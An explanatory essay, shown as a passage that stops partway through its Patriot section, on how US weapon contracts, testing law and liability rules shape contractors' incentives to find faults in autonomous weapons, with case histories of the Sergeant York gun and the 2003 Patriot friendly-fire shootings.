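# Defense contractor incentives and the testing of autonomous weapons

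## How weapons are bought and tested, and what contractors gain or lose from testing

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Ship defenses that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades, and armed forces are now buying drones, uncrewed boats and pilotless aircraft with some of the same abilities. Private companies build most of these weapons under contracts that set what they earn, when they must deliver and who pays when something breaks. These terms also affect how much anyone wants to learn from a test, because finding a fault adds expense and delay before it saves any money or time. Most of the evidence is American, because the United States publishes more audits and test reports than other countries.

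Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a system matches its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that it does what its users need. Suppose a specification requires a drone boat to stop within two seconds of losing its radio link. A boat that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if crews find that it keeps stopping because harbor traffic breaks the link every few minutes.

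### From requirement to fielding

A US weapon begins as a requirement, a military service's statement of what it needs. A military program office then plans the work, awards contracts, and answers for cost and schedule. On the traditional route, which the Pentagon calls major capability acquisition, the program goes through technology development, system development and production. Major reviews called milestone decisions separate these phases, and the official in charge of a review can hold the program back. The route is slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, put the average time to a first usable capability at about 12 years across 79 major programs in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

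The contractor and the program office run developmental testing during design to find and fix faults. Much of what the government knows at this stage comes from the contractor. Test officials in some programs run trials themselves, while those in others review the contractor's data. Operational testing comes later, under realistic conditions and with ordinary military users, to judge whether the weapon works in combat. Each service has an agency for operational testing. The National Academies trace these agencies to the early 1970s, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign this testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users.

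The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the service agencies' operational testing. Congress created the director's office, also called DOT&E, in 1983. The director's powers come mainly from section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Operational testing of a major program cannot start until the director has approved the test plan in writing, including its funding. The director also decides how many copies of the weapon the program must buy for the test. Afterwards, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The program may not go beyond low-rate production, the small early batches, until the operational test is complete and Congress has the report.

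The director can delay a program by refusing an inadequate test plan, but a damning report does not by itself forbid production, and the Pentagon's leadership makes the final decision. The law also lets the department put an unproven weapon into use before the full-production decision, requiring only that the director report as soon as practicable. Testers traditionally use weapons from the early batches, so a production line is already running when the operational test begins. Starting production before testing is finished is called concurrency, and it makes problems found late more expensive to fix, since workers must also repair the weapons they have already built.

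The same statute limits the manufacturer's role in testing. Its employees may not take part in conducting the operational test of a major program, except in roles they would also fill when the weapon is in combat, such as maintenance. A firm that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. The program pays for the required tests from its own funds. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers rely on programs for funding and have none of their own to invest in tools, which makes digital test equipment hard to get when a program has little money. The office that wants the weapon to pass therefore also pays for the tests, and the main check on this is DOT&E's approval of the budget.

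In practice, the program manager coordinates this work. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for Pentagon buyers, the manager runs testing from a master document that lists each phase's objectives, entrance and exit criteria, place in the schedule and funding source.

### What each kind of contract does to the discovery of a fault

Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a missile-detection project with an estimated cost of $10 million and a fixed fee of $2 million. If the work costs more than estimated, the government pays the difference and the firm still receives its $2 million. A fault found in testing costs the firm nothing directly, because the government pays for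 the diagnosis, the repair and the second test. But the firm also has less reason to avoid mistakes, since it does not pay for them. According to federal purchasing rules, this contract type gives firms "only a minimum incentive to control costs".

Some cost-plus contracts tie part of the fee to a government evaluation. In another of the service's examples, a drone developer can earn up to $10 million on top of a base fee, depending on how officials rate its technical performance, cost control and adherence to schedule. Finding a fault early in testing may help the technical rating, but finding it late damages the ratings for cost and schedule.

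Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor receives a set price and bears any overruns, so each repair comes out of its profit. The firm still has good reason to look hard for faults while the design is open, because fixing them costs more once production has started. Its interest changes near delivery, because the firm must pay to fix a fault found before the government accepts the weapon, while the government may have to pay for one found years later, depending on the warranty. Under a fixed-price incentive contract, the two parties share overruns by formula. If the target profit is $100 million and the contractor's share of overruns is 20%, a $100 million overrun cuts its profit to $80 million.

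In 2024 Boeing told investors that its losses on fixed-price development programs had grown, citing the T-7A training jet and the KC-46A tanker. Such large losses give a company a strong motive to limit further rework, but they are not evidence that Boeing tested either aircraft less.

It is uncertain how much contract type matters in practice. GAO's *Cost-Type Contracts* (2020) compared 21 weapon programs and found that the type of contract did not affect how well they kept to their cost or schedule estimates. This is evidence against the simple claim that one type of contract disciplines contractors better than another. But GAO measured cost and schedule, and a program can meet its estimates for both even if the weapon has an undiscovered fault.

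In April 2026, Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), made fixed-price contracts the default across the government. Officials must justify any other type in writing, and for Pentagon contracts above $100 million, the department's head or a delegate must approve it. Research and the pre-production development of major systems are exempt from that approval. Most developmental testing takes place during this work, which can therefore stay on cost-plus terms more easily than production can.

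Many contracts also contain production options, clauses that let the government order further batches at an agreed price until a certain date. After that date, the two sides must negotiate again, and the price may rise or a rival firm may compete for the order. If a serious fault is found a month before the deadline, the contractor may lose the order and the program office may lose the agreed price. Both then have a reason to call the fault minor, or to agree that the weapon can be accepted now and repaired later. This is an inference from how such clauses work, and auditors have not measured it.

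### The fast routes

Other transaction agreements are flexible contracts, mostly for prototypes, that are exempt from many federal procurement rules. The government and the contractor negotiate the terms from scratch, which attracts companies that do not normally sell to the military. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed $1.8 billion through them in fiscal 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO also warned that the agreements can reduce oversight of contractors' costs.

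If the government awarded a prototype agreement competitively and the prototype meets the agreement's success criteria, the Pentagon can give the same firm the production work without a new competition. A small agreement can therefore lead to a far larger one, which gives the firm a strong reason to do well in the trials that count toward those criteria. A firm with a sound product should welcome demanding trials, which its rivals might fail. But the parties negotiate the criteria, and a firm with a weak product benefits from easy ones. The Pentagon cannot readily check the results of these agreements because it does not systematically track which ones lead to standard production contracts.

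A contractor can win a very large production contract before its product is ready. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for an augmented-reality headset meant, among other things, to help soldiers acquire targets. Hardware and software problems then caused delays, and the Army scaled the program back. Some buyers are more careful when they move to production. Of 18 weapon efforts in GAO's sample, 10 planned to switch to standard contracts at that stage, which officials said would give them a better view of costs.

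The middle tier of acquisition is a purchasing route on which a program may use either a standard contract or an other transaction agreement. One version, rapid prototyping, aims to demonstrate a capability in an operational environment within five years, and can leave the military with a usable interim weapon. The other, rapid fielding, aims to start production within six months and finish fielding within five years. Both skip many of the usual steps. The law barring full production before an operational test applies to major defense acquisition programs, which middle-tier programs normally are not. DOT&E can still oversee them, because the Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) lets DOT&E's director select programs on any purchasing route. In its 2026 annual assessment of weapon programs, GAO found that the cost of the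 middle-tier portfolio had risen mainly because more of the largest and most time-consuming programs were using the route.

A five-year limit pushes a program to get hardware to users early, when changes are cheap. It also makes a failed trial near the end harder to recover from, for the program office as much as for the firm.

### Pressure on the buyer's side

Government program managers can also lose from testing. Congress usually gives the Pentagon two years to commit research and development money and three years to commit most procurement money. After that, an office can't use the uncommitted money for new work, and Congress may cut the next budget of an office that spends slowly. A program manager whose weapon fails a test late in the fiscal year may have to choose between awarding a contract despite the failure and delaying the award, which could mean losing the funds for it.

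Military program managers plausibly also have a career incentive to pass milestones rather than look for faults. A manager often holds the post for only a few years. Passing a milestone in that time is a visible achievement, while a successor will have to deal with any fault that appears in the field five years later. The service behind the program also has a stake in it, since it may have promised the weapon to commanders or retired an older one to pay for it. These incentives can affect people acting in good faith, and they are little evidence of what any particular officer did.

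The audit evidence points more to optimism than to concealment. GAO found that programs regularly start with unrealistic business cases, including acquisition officials' optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform in tests. When testing reveals unknown deficiencies, costs rise, schedules slip and capabilities shrink, and programs cite the deficiencies as a reason for delay. GAO compares testing to the canary in the coal mine. On this account, programs blame testing for problems that the original plan created, and people who accepted that plan have a motive to reduce testing.

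Habits inside the test organizations can delay repairs. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically did not share findings until the final report was signed. Engineers therefore learned of faults late, when repairs cost more and met more resistance.

### The government contractor defense

A company's interest in finding a fault also depends on what it will pay if the weapon hurts someone. In the United States, a judge-made rule limits that payment. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. The Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) that federal interests can block such a suit, and sent the case back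 for the lower court to apply the rule.

Under *Boyle*, state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment when three conditions hold:

- the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned in the majority opinion that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that juries should not second-guess the government's choice. He added that contractors would raise their prices to cover the risk of lawsuits, so the government would end up paying.

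Scalia explained that without the requirement to warn, the defense would give manufacturers a reason to withhold what they knew, since telling the government might disrupt the contract and silence would bring no liability. But the requirement covers only known dangers, so a firm that never ran the test has nothing to disclose. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the defense would apply however blatant the defect, "so long as the contractor missed it". The majority had rejected a stricter rule, partly because it would put a contractor that took part in the design at risk unless it identified every defect. Contractors therefore keep much of the incentive to avoid looking for faults, even though *Boyle* removes much of the incentive to hide the ones they find.

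The defense does not cover a unit that departs from the approved design. It also generally does not cover stock products that the government orders by model number, because no official chose the disputed feature. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), a suit by a soldier injured by a suicide bomber at a base in Afghanistan, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that *Boyle* protects a contractor only where the government directed what the plaintiff is suing over. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a contractor would generally have no protection where the specifications did not address the defect.

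That reading could matter for autonomous weapons. A specification may state how often software must recognize a tank without prescribing how it should tell a tank from a tractor, and a firm may develop a drone with its own money and sell it as a standard product. In both cases *Boyle* seems to protect the firm less than it would for a helicopter hatch designed to government order. But no court has settled the point, and injured people face other obstacles, including military secrecy and the difficulty of suing from abroad. For now, a firm can reasonably expect to pay for only part of the harm caused by a fault in a fielded weapon, and sometimes for none of it.

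### An invented example

These figures are made up, in arbitrary units of money. A test costs the firm 5 and has a 30% chance of finding a fault, which costs the firm 20 to fix. Without the test, the same fault goes into the field and causes 200 in harm.

Testing costs the firm 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 on average. Not testing leads to average harm of 0.3 × 200 = 60, of which the firm bears some share *s*. The firm gains financially from the test only if 60 × *s* is more than 11, so *s* must be above about 18%. The buyer gains in any case. If the firm pays for the test, the buyer avoids its share of the harm at no cost. Even a buyer that bore all the harm and paid the full 11 would gain 49 on average.

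Changing the contract changes the threshold.

| Invented contract terms | Average cost of testing to the firm | Share of the harm above which the firm gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 11 | 18% |
| Fixed-price incentive, firm bears 20% of the added cost | 2.2 | 4% |
| Cost-plus with a fixed fee | 0 | any share above zero |
| Fixed price, and finding the fault loses the firm an expiring option worth 30 in profit | 20 | 33% |

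The cost-plus line makes that contract look better than it is, because it leaves out later orders that the firm might lose by revealing a fault. The option line shows how a deadline can outweigh the price of the repair. Where *Boyle* brings the firm's share close to zero, a fixed-price firm loses by testing under either set of terms in the table. A buyer that wants the test must then pay for it, require it in the contract or add a warranty that raises the firm's share.

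The example also assumes that an untested fault will certainly appear in service. If there were only a 50% chance of that, the fixed-price threshold would double to about 37%.

### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

Many faults in autonomous weapons are rare. The software works on most targets and fails on an unusual one. If each trial independently has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually find the failure rate at which that chance is 5%. If all *n* trials succeed, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher.

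If a weapon completes 30 trials without a fault, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. A weapon with that failure rate would still pass all 30 trials 5% of the time. One that fails once in a hundred uses would pass about 74% of the time, so a test of this size has only about a one-in-four chance of exposing the fault. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, testers need about 2,995 trials without a fault, or about 4,740 if one trial fails. For a faultless series, dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate.

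No program test-fires 3,000 live missiles, so simulation is the obvious way to add trials. Army test officials told GAO that digital models of their vehicle ranges let them run far more repetitions than a physical range allows, and in weather the range may not have that day. But a simulated success is evidence about the weapon only to the extent that the model is accurate. Under the U.S. Code, major programs must complete operational testing before full production, and an assessment based exclusively on modeling or simulation does not meet that requirement.

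Trials must resemble combat to show how reliable a weapon will be there. Thirty successful runs over a desert range in good weather are evidence only of how the weapon performs in those conditions. An enemy who jams signals, sets out decoys or hides among civilians changes the failure rate, and running more easy trials won't show by how much. The Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing therefore calls for production-representative weapons, trained operators, extreme environments and the full range of expected threats. Each of these requirements makes trials more expensive, which pushes programs to run fewer of them.

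Relying on earlier test results also means assuming that the weapon has not changed. A software update that changes only a display may leave the old evidence valid, but one that changes how the weapon recognizes targets may invalidate most of it. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), Schmidt and Guertin, two former directors of DOT&E, and a co-author warn that one faulty line of code can spread failures across connected systems, and that the Pentagon can now field software faster than it can assess it. They note that the Navy updated the Aegis combat system on a warship at sea in 2024. The department's instruction requires testers to review whether later changes have affected data they had already accepted, so after each release they must judge how much of it still counts. Software that learns its behavior from data makes that judgment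 harder and needs its own test methods. In the worst case, none of the earlier evidence counts, and a program that issued an update every three months and had to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 each time would need about 33 trials a day without a failure.

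## The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, 1977–1985

Between 1977 and 1985 the US Army tried to buy an anti-aircraft gun whose computer would choose and aim at targets. The Army called it DIVAD, short for division air defense, and later named it the Sergeant York after a hero of the First World War. The gun was meant to travel with tanks, shoot down helicopters and ground-attack aircraft, and replace the older, simpler Vulcan gun. The Army planned to buy 614 guns for $4.04 billion. Ford Aerospace, a subsidiary of the carmaker, had delivered 64 by August 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the program.

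The Army wanted the first units in service in about six and a half years. Seven comparable Army weapons had taken an average of nearly 12 years, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), an audit finished after the cancellation. To save time, the Army told the competing firms to build from parts that already worked elsewhere. Ford combined an old tank chassis, twin 40-millimeter guns from the Swedish firm Bofors, and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter's. The main new work, joining these parts through a computer, proved harder than the Army had expected.

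### How the gun chose and aimed at targets

The radar searched for aircraft, and an electronic query checked whether each one was friendly. The computer then showed the crew the targets as symbols marked by type and priority. Babbitt, Seven and Muckler (1989) describe the most automated setting, Radar Auto, in *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)*. The computer turned the turret toward the highest-priority target within range and calculated how far ahead of it and how high to aim. When a solid cue appeared on the display, a crew member pulled the trigger. The computer could stop the firing while the crew member was still holding the trigger. In this setting software selected the target, but the gun was not quite an autonomous weapon system because a person had to start the firing.

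The crew could also pick a target with a cursor, or find one by eye and measure its range with a laser. In the 1985 trials, crews mostly controlled the turret themselves, because in Radar Auto it could swing round suddenly and dangerously. GAO also reported that no sound warned the driver, whose head might be sticking out of the hatch, that the turret was turning. Babbitt and her co-authors studied 271 engagements from these trials and found signs that some of the automation had slowed the gun's response.

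The gun's computer had to predict where a fast aircraft would be when the shell arrived. A shell averaging 700 meters per second takes 4.3 seconds to reach an aircraft 3 kilometers away, and in that time an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers about a kilometer. If the pilot starts to turn as the gun fires, accelerating sideways at three times gravity, the aircraft ends up about 270 meters from where the computer aimed, too far away for the gun's shells, which burst within a few feet of a target. General James Maloney, a senior Army air defense officer, conceded that no computer could handle an aircraft that kept changing course, according to *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (Washington Monthly, 1984). The article is a hostile account by a journalist who had followed the program for years. One of Maloney's aides told the magazine that the Army did not expect Soviet aircraft to take evasive action,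 and that helicopters would be the gun's main targets.

Hovering helicopters were difficult for a different reason. The radar picked out moving objects by the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object approaches or recedes, and the body of a hovering helicopter produces little such change. Officials who knew the test results told European Stars and Stripes (1985) that the software was never able to distinguish low-flying and hovering aircraft from trees, rocks and hills.

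The best-known story about the gun is that its radar once locked on to a latrine fan. *Washington Monthly* traced the story to Michael Duffy, a reporter for the trade publication *Defense Week*, and said Ford officials had asked him to call the object a "building fan" or "exhaust fan". A radar that detects rotor blades could plausibly respond to a fan, and Ford's reported request suggests that something like this happened, but no published test record confirms it. Adam (1987), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, listed it among stories about the gun that were not necessarily true, along with one that the gun swung toward a reviewing stand in February 1982 and sent officers running for cover.

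### The contract and what the tests had shown

In January 1978 the Army gave Ford and General Dynamics fixed-price contracts to develop competing prototypes over 29 months. It deliberately limited its oversight to a two-day review at each company every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' own reports. The Army set 12 firm requirements and listed 43 more that the companies could trade away to cut costs. Ford, for example, left out night vision.

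This policy kept rival officials from interfering, but it also limited the information the government received. Joseph Sherick, the Defense Department's inspector general, told the Senate in September 1984 that it had "afforded minimal test information to the Government", in testimony quoted by Acquisition Talk's *Prediction problems in the acquisition process* (2019). The program's manager had warned in 1978 that there might be too little information to justify its budget. GAO found that the shortage of data contributed to the loss of first-year production funding, which delayed the production decision by 18 months, even though the policy was intended to save time.

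The first government test was a competition between the prototypes in 1980. Neither was as mature as the Army had expected. *Washington Monthly* reported that Ford's gun scored 9 hits, none of them against drones that imitated airplanes, while General Dynamics' gun scored 19. GAO did not dispute the Army's preference for Ford, but thought it might have been wiser to develop both prototypes further before choosing. The Army chose Ford in May 1981. The new contract contained three fixed-price production options, each tied to a calendar date rather than a test result.

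| Option | Guns | Target price | What tests had shown by then | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, May 1982 | 50 | $350.1 million | A check test had not shown that Ford had corrected all the faults found in 1980 | Army ordered |
| Second, 1983 | 96 | $438.5 million | Army testers had rejected the prototype as unfit for their reliability test | Army ordered |
| Third, 1984 | 117 | Not published in GAO's audit | Production guns were late and had had no realistic trial | Pentagon postponed |

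GAO had warned the Army before each of the two orders. In February 1982, GAO's *Tests and Evaluations Still in Progress Should Indicate Division Air Defense Gun's Potential Effectiveness* (1982) advised that nobody could yet assess the gun reliably. Eleven months later, *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) reported that Ford and the program office were jointly running some of the reliability tests that independent Army testers would normally run.

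Congress received even less information. In one test of durability and reliability, the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles, but it fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles. The summary sent to Congress mentioned only that there had been fewer events than planned, a senior GAO official told the Senate (Connor, 1984).

The options held down the price, and GAO considered them the program's most effective cost control. But Army officials defended each order partly by arguing that if they waited, the options would expire and the Army would lose a good price. GAO concluded that the officials had given this argument too much weight.

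The effect on Ford was probably the reverse, since a seller that loses money on each unit is better off if the buyer lets the option lapse. *U.S., Ford Sign Settlement on Sgt. York Program* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) cites people close to Ford who said the company had expected to lose more than $200 million on the program, and another informed source who called that figure greatly exaggerated. Maloney said that Ford "would have taken a bath" on the third option, because it would have had to fix the hardware that missed the specification at its own expense.

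Accounts of the lobbying also conflict. *Washington Monthly* noted that Ford's team included four recently retired three-star generals, and that James Ambrose, who had overseen the gun's development at Ford Aerospace, was the highest-ranking Army official at the 1982 review that approved production. In June 1983, when the House debated an amendment to kill the program, the four members who defended the gun at length came from places that built it or its parts, or would host it. But Maloney, who supported the program, found Ford's efforts in Washington "less than vigorous". These connections could have influenced the decisions, but none of the audits showed that they did.

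### Congress creates an independent testing office

Before 1983, the Pentagon official who oversaw operational testing worked under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was also responsible for developing new weapons. Members of both parties argued that the department was in effect grading its own work. Critics cited several weapons, including the Sergeant York. In September 1983, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in Public Law 98-94.

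The law required the director to be a civilian appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense, reports to Congress every year, and has access to the department's test records. Congress barred the secretary from assigning the director responsibility for developmental testing, so that the office would not judge its own work. These provisions protect the director from the officials who run weapon programs, but not from the secretary or the president.

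The office started slowly. A year after the law passed, an Air Force general was still its acting head. In its 1984 briefing *Defense Procurement Information Papers Campaign 84*, the watchdog group POGO accused the department of subverting the reform.

The law also came too late to affect the first two Sergeant York orders, and it might not have stopped them anyway, because it restricts only full production. GAO recommended that accelerated programs do enough testing to find major shortcomings before even initial production begins. The Pentagon agreed in principle but considered its existing rules sufficient. GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented, because the Sergeant York program no longer existed.

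### The tests of 1984 and 1985

Ford delivered the first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering then forbade the Army to use the third option until it had solid test results. The Army tested three guns over five days that summer at Fort Bliss, Texas. Ford maintained and repaired the guns and helped process the data. Connor told the Senate that the guns had hit moving targets and followed several aircraft at once, but had trouble keeping up with tanks, coping with jamming at longer distances and staying in working order.

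Critics accused the Army of making the target easy to find. According to *Washington Monthly*, testers fitted a drone helicopter with a lens-shaped reflector that sends radar energy back toward its source. When the gun still could not find the drone, they added more reflectors until the drone had four. Army officers replied that the drone was smaller than a Soviet attack helicopter and that the reflectors made up the difference. An unnamed Pentagon radar expert told the magazine that the testers had added many times more reflection than this required. Adjusting a small drone to resemble a larger aircraft is legitimate, so the dispute is over how much reflection the testers added, and the detailed results were classified. GAO's criticism was milder but did not depend on the amount of reflection. It called the trial inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and the numbers too small.

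Weinberger ordered a fuller series of tests, which cost $54 million according to Time. From December 1984 to May 1985, the Army tested whether production guns met the contract's specifications. They met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, and Army analysts considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. The system that powered and moved the gun ran for 36 hours between failures, when the requirement was 260. The whole weapon ran for 21 hours between failures, when the requirement was 37.

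The operational test came next, from April to June. In simulated battles at Fort Hunter Liggett, California, aircraft attacked a ground force defended by either Sergeant Yorks or Vulcans. Lasers replaced live fire, and each trial lasted 30 minutes. The Army had decided in advance that the new gun would pass if the force lost 27 to 36 percent less to air attack than it did with the Vulcan.

The test produced only 51 valid trials, and Army evaluators disagreed about how to analyze them. The Army center that ran the simulated battles relied mainly on the more than 1,200 chances that the Sergeant Yorks had to engage an aircraft, and found the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency counted whole trials, excluded those in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun had met the standard. Neither method was ideal. The center's sample was larger, but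 chances within one trial shared the same crews, terrain and tactics, so they provided less evidence than 1,200 independent results would. The agency reduced an already small sample after the test was over. The Pentagon told GAO that the center's finding had been an early look, and that better data were available for the final assessment.

The Army's official position on August 22 was that the gun protected troops significantly better than the Vulcan but failed against helicopters hovering beyond its range. DOT&E used the same data and concluded that the gun was a marginal improvement and did not protect the force adequately. These conclusions are partly compatible, since a gun can be better than a poor predecessor and still leave the troops it defends with heavy losses.

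The evaluators had less reason to disagree about reliability. The Army required the gun to be ready for use 90 percent of the time, but it was ready at most 64 percent of the time. The Army's test agency estimated 33 percent when it included time spent waiting for parts and paperwork. DOT&E concluded that the gun was unsuitable for combat.

Ford's warranty did not cover these operational failures. It was unusually broad in requiring Ford to correct faults of design as well as workmanship, but a fault counted only if the gun fell short of its specification in developmental tests. The government therefore kept the risk that a gun could pass verification but fail validation, as the previous section uses those terms.

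### The cancellation and the case for the gun

Weinberger announced the cancellation on August 27, 1985. He said the tests had shown only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985). Congress had also required him to certify that the gun met its contract specifications before production could continue. The gun did not meet 22 of them, so he could hardly have certified it.

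The Army's main objection was that the test had been unfairly hard. The gun could hit targets out to about four kilometers, but the helicopters in the final trials could hover and shoot from six. Ambrose told *European Stars and Stripes* that the Army had pointed out this mismatch and argued that Soviet pilots would rarely hit anything from that distance in the hills and cloud of Europe. Pentagon officials overruled the Army. Even *Washington Monthly* thought the long-range threat was exaggerated. The objection is a fair defense of the gun's designers, who had worked to an earlier requirement, but it does not explain the breakdowns.

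The Army also argued that canceling the program so late would save little money. Five days before the announcement, it told Weinberger that it could have 263 guns for another $200 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986). It had already spent $1.2 billion. The final bill, settled in 1989, was $1.445 billion, so closing the program cost about as much as the Army had requested to finish the guns. But if the Army had finished them, it would have had to crew, supply and repair them for years. Weinberger was also comparing cancellation with the full program, which he expected to cost about $3 billion more.

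Ford said that it had supported the program completely. Army officials thought that Ford had kept to the letter of its contract, and the government ended the work for its own convenience, without declaring Ford in default. Some in the Army also blamed the schedule, under which prototypes went to test ranges before Ford had time to correct them. The inspector general accused Ford of overcharging by $84 million, mainly by quoting higher prices for parts than it later paid suppliers. The Army disputed this. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Ford agreed in 1989 to pay $200,000 to settle claims from Pentagon audits of the program, without admitting liability.

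GAO judged the accelerated strategy harmful on the whole, but did not blame it for the technical faults, which can arise in any complex weapon. The Army had bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System in much the same way and fielded it in just over six years. However, that system did not have to find or follow moving targets, and the Army set aside time for an operational test before full production. The comparison suggests that a fast schedule is more dangerous when a weapon's hardest task is recognizing and tracking targets, because only realistic trials show whether it can do so.

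### The Bradley and the live-fire law

A second dispute in the same years was over what happens to a crew when the enemy hits its vehicle. The Bradley is an armored infantry carrier packed with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who worked on testing in the Pentagon, pressed the Army to fire Soviet-type anti-tank weapons at fully loaded Bradleys. The Army preferred to start with components and with vehicles carrying no fuel or live ammunition, and to estimate the rest with computer models. It argued that destroying a vehicle was expensive and taught engineers little. Burton answered that fire and exploding ammunition were the main dangers to the soldiers inside, and that the models predicted them poorly. The Army eventually fired at loaded vehicles, and it gave later Bradleys more armor and liners that catch fragments.

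Congress turned Burton's position into law in 1986. Before a major system designed to protect its users can go beyond low-rate production, the military must load and equip one for combat and fire at it with weapons it is likely to face. The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the department will assess survivability instead. Major munitions and missiles must undergo a similar test of whether they destroy their targets. In 1994 Congress gave DOT&E the job of overseeing live-fire testing. The survivability rule covers only systems designed to protect their users, so it often won't apply to a drone with nobody aboard.

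## The Patriot missile shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defense system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar was tracking him. The Pentagon's later policy on autonomy in weapons calls shootings like these "unintended engagements." Unlike the Sergeant York, the Patriot had been in service for nearly 20 years, and tests and exercises had repeatedly shown that it could classify friendly aircraft as enemies.

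### How a Patriot battery identifies its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station where two soldiers watch the screens, and up to eight launchers. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. The Army fielded the system in 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and Raytheon, the main contractor, later upgraded it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well.

The Patriot's computer classifies each object the radar detects by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers a friend-or-foe query. A transponder on a friendly aircraft replies to this query with a code. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes the Patriot an autonomous weapon system in that mode.

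*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. The Patriot operates much lower than Safeguard, in crowded airspace where classification errors are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but it changed its practice after the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement.

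The Patriot's mission in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. In both fatal cases, the system fired at an aircraft it had classified as a missile.

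### The Tornado, 23 March

Early on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry's findings. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query, received no reply, and fired. Their missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

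The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Friend-or-foe identification failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. The battery could not fall back on Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and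 lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, and described the launch as the crew's decision.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, though they may be measuring different intervals. The difference matters because the board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire.

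### The F-16, 24 or 25 March

A day or two later, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* dates the incident to 24 March, and CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* dates it to 25 March. The pilot believed an enemy battery was targeting him and disabled the Patriot battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

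According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Patriot's crew had left it in automatic operation while they took cover, and the system had identified the F-16 as an enemy. If so, no operator was at the screen to correct the error.

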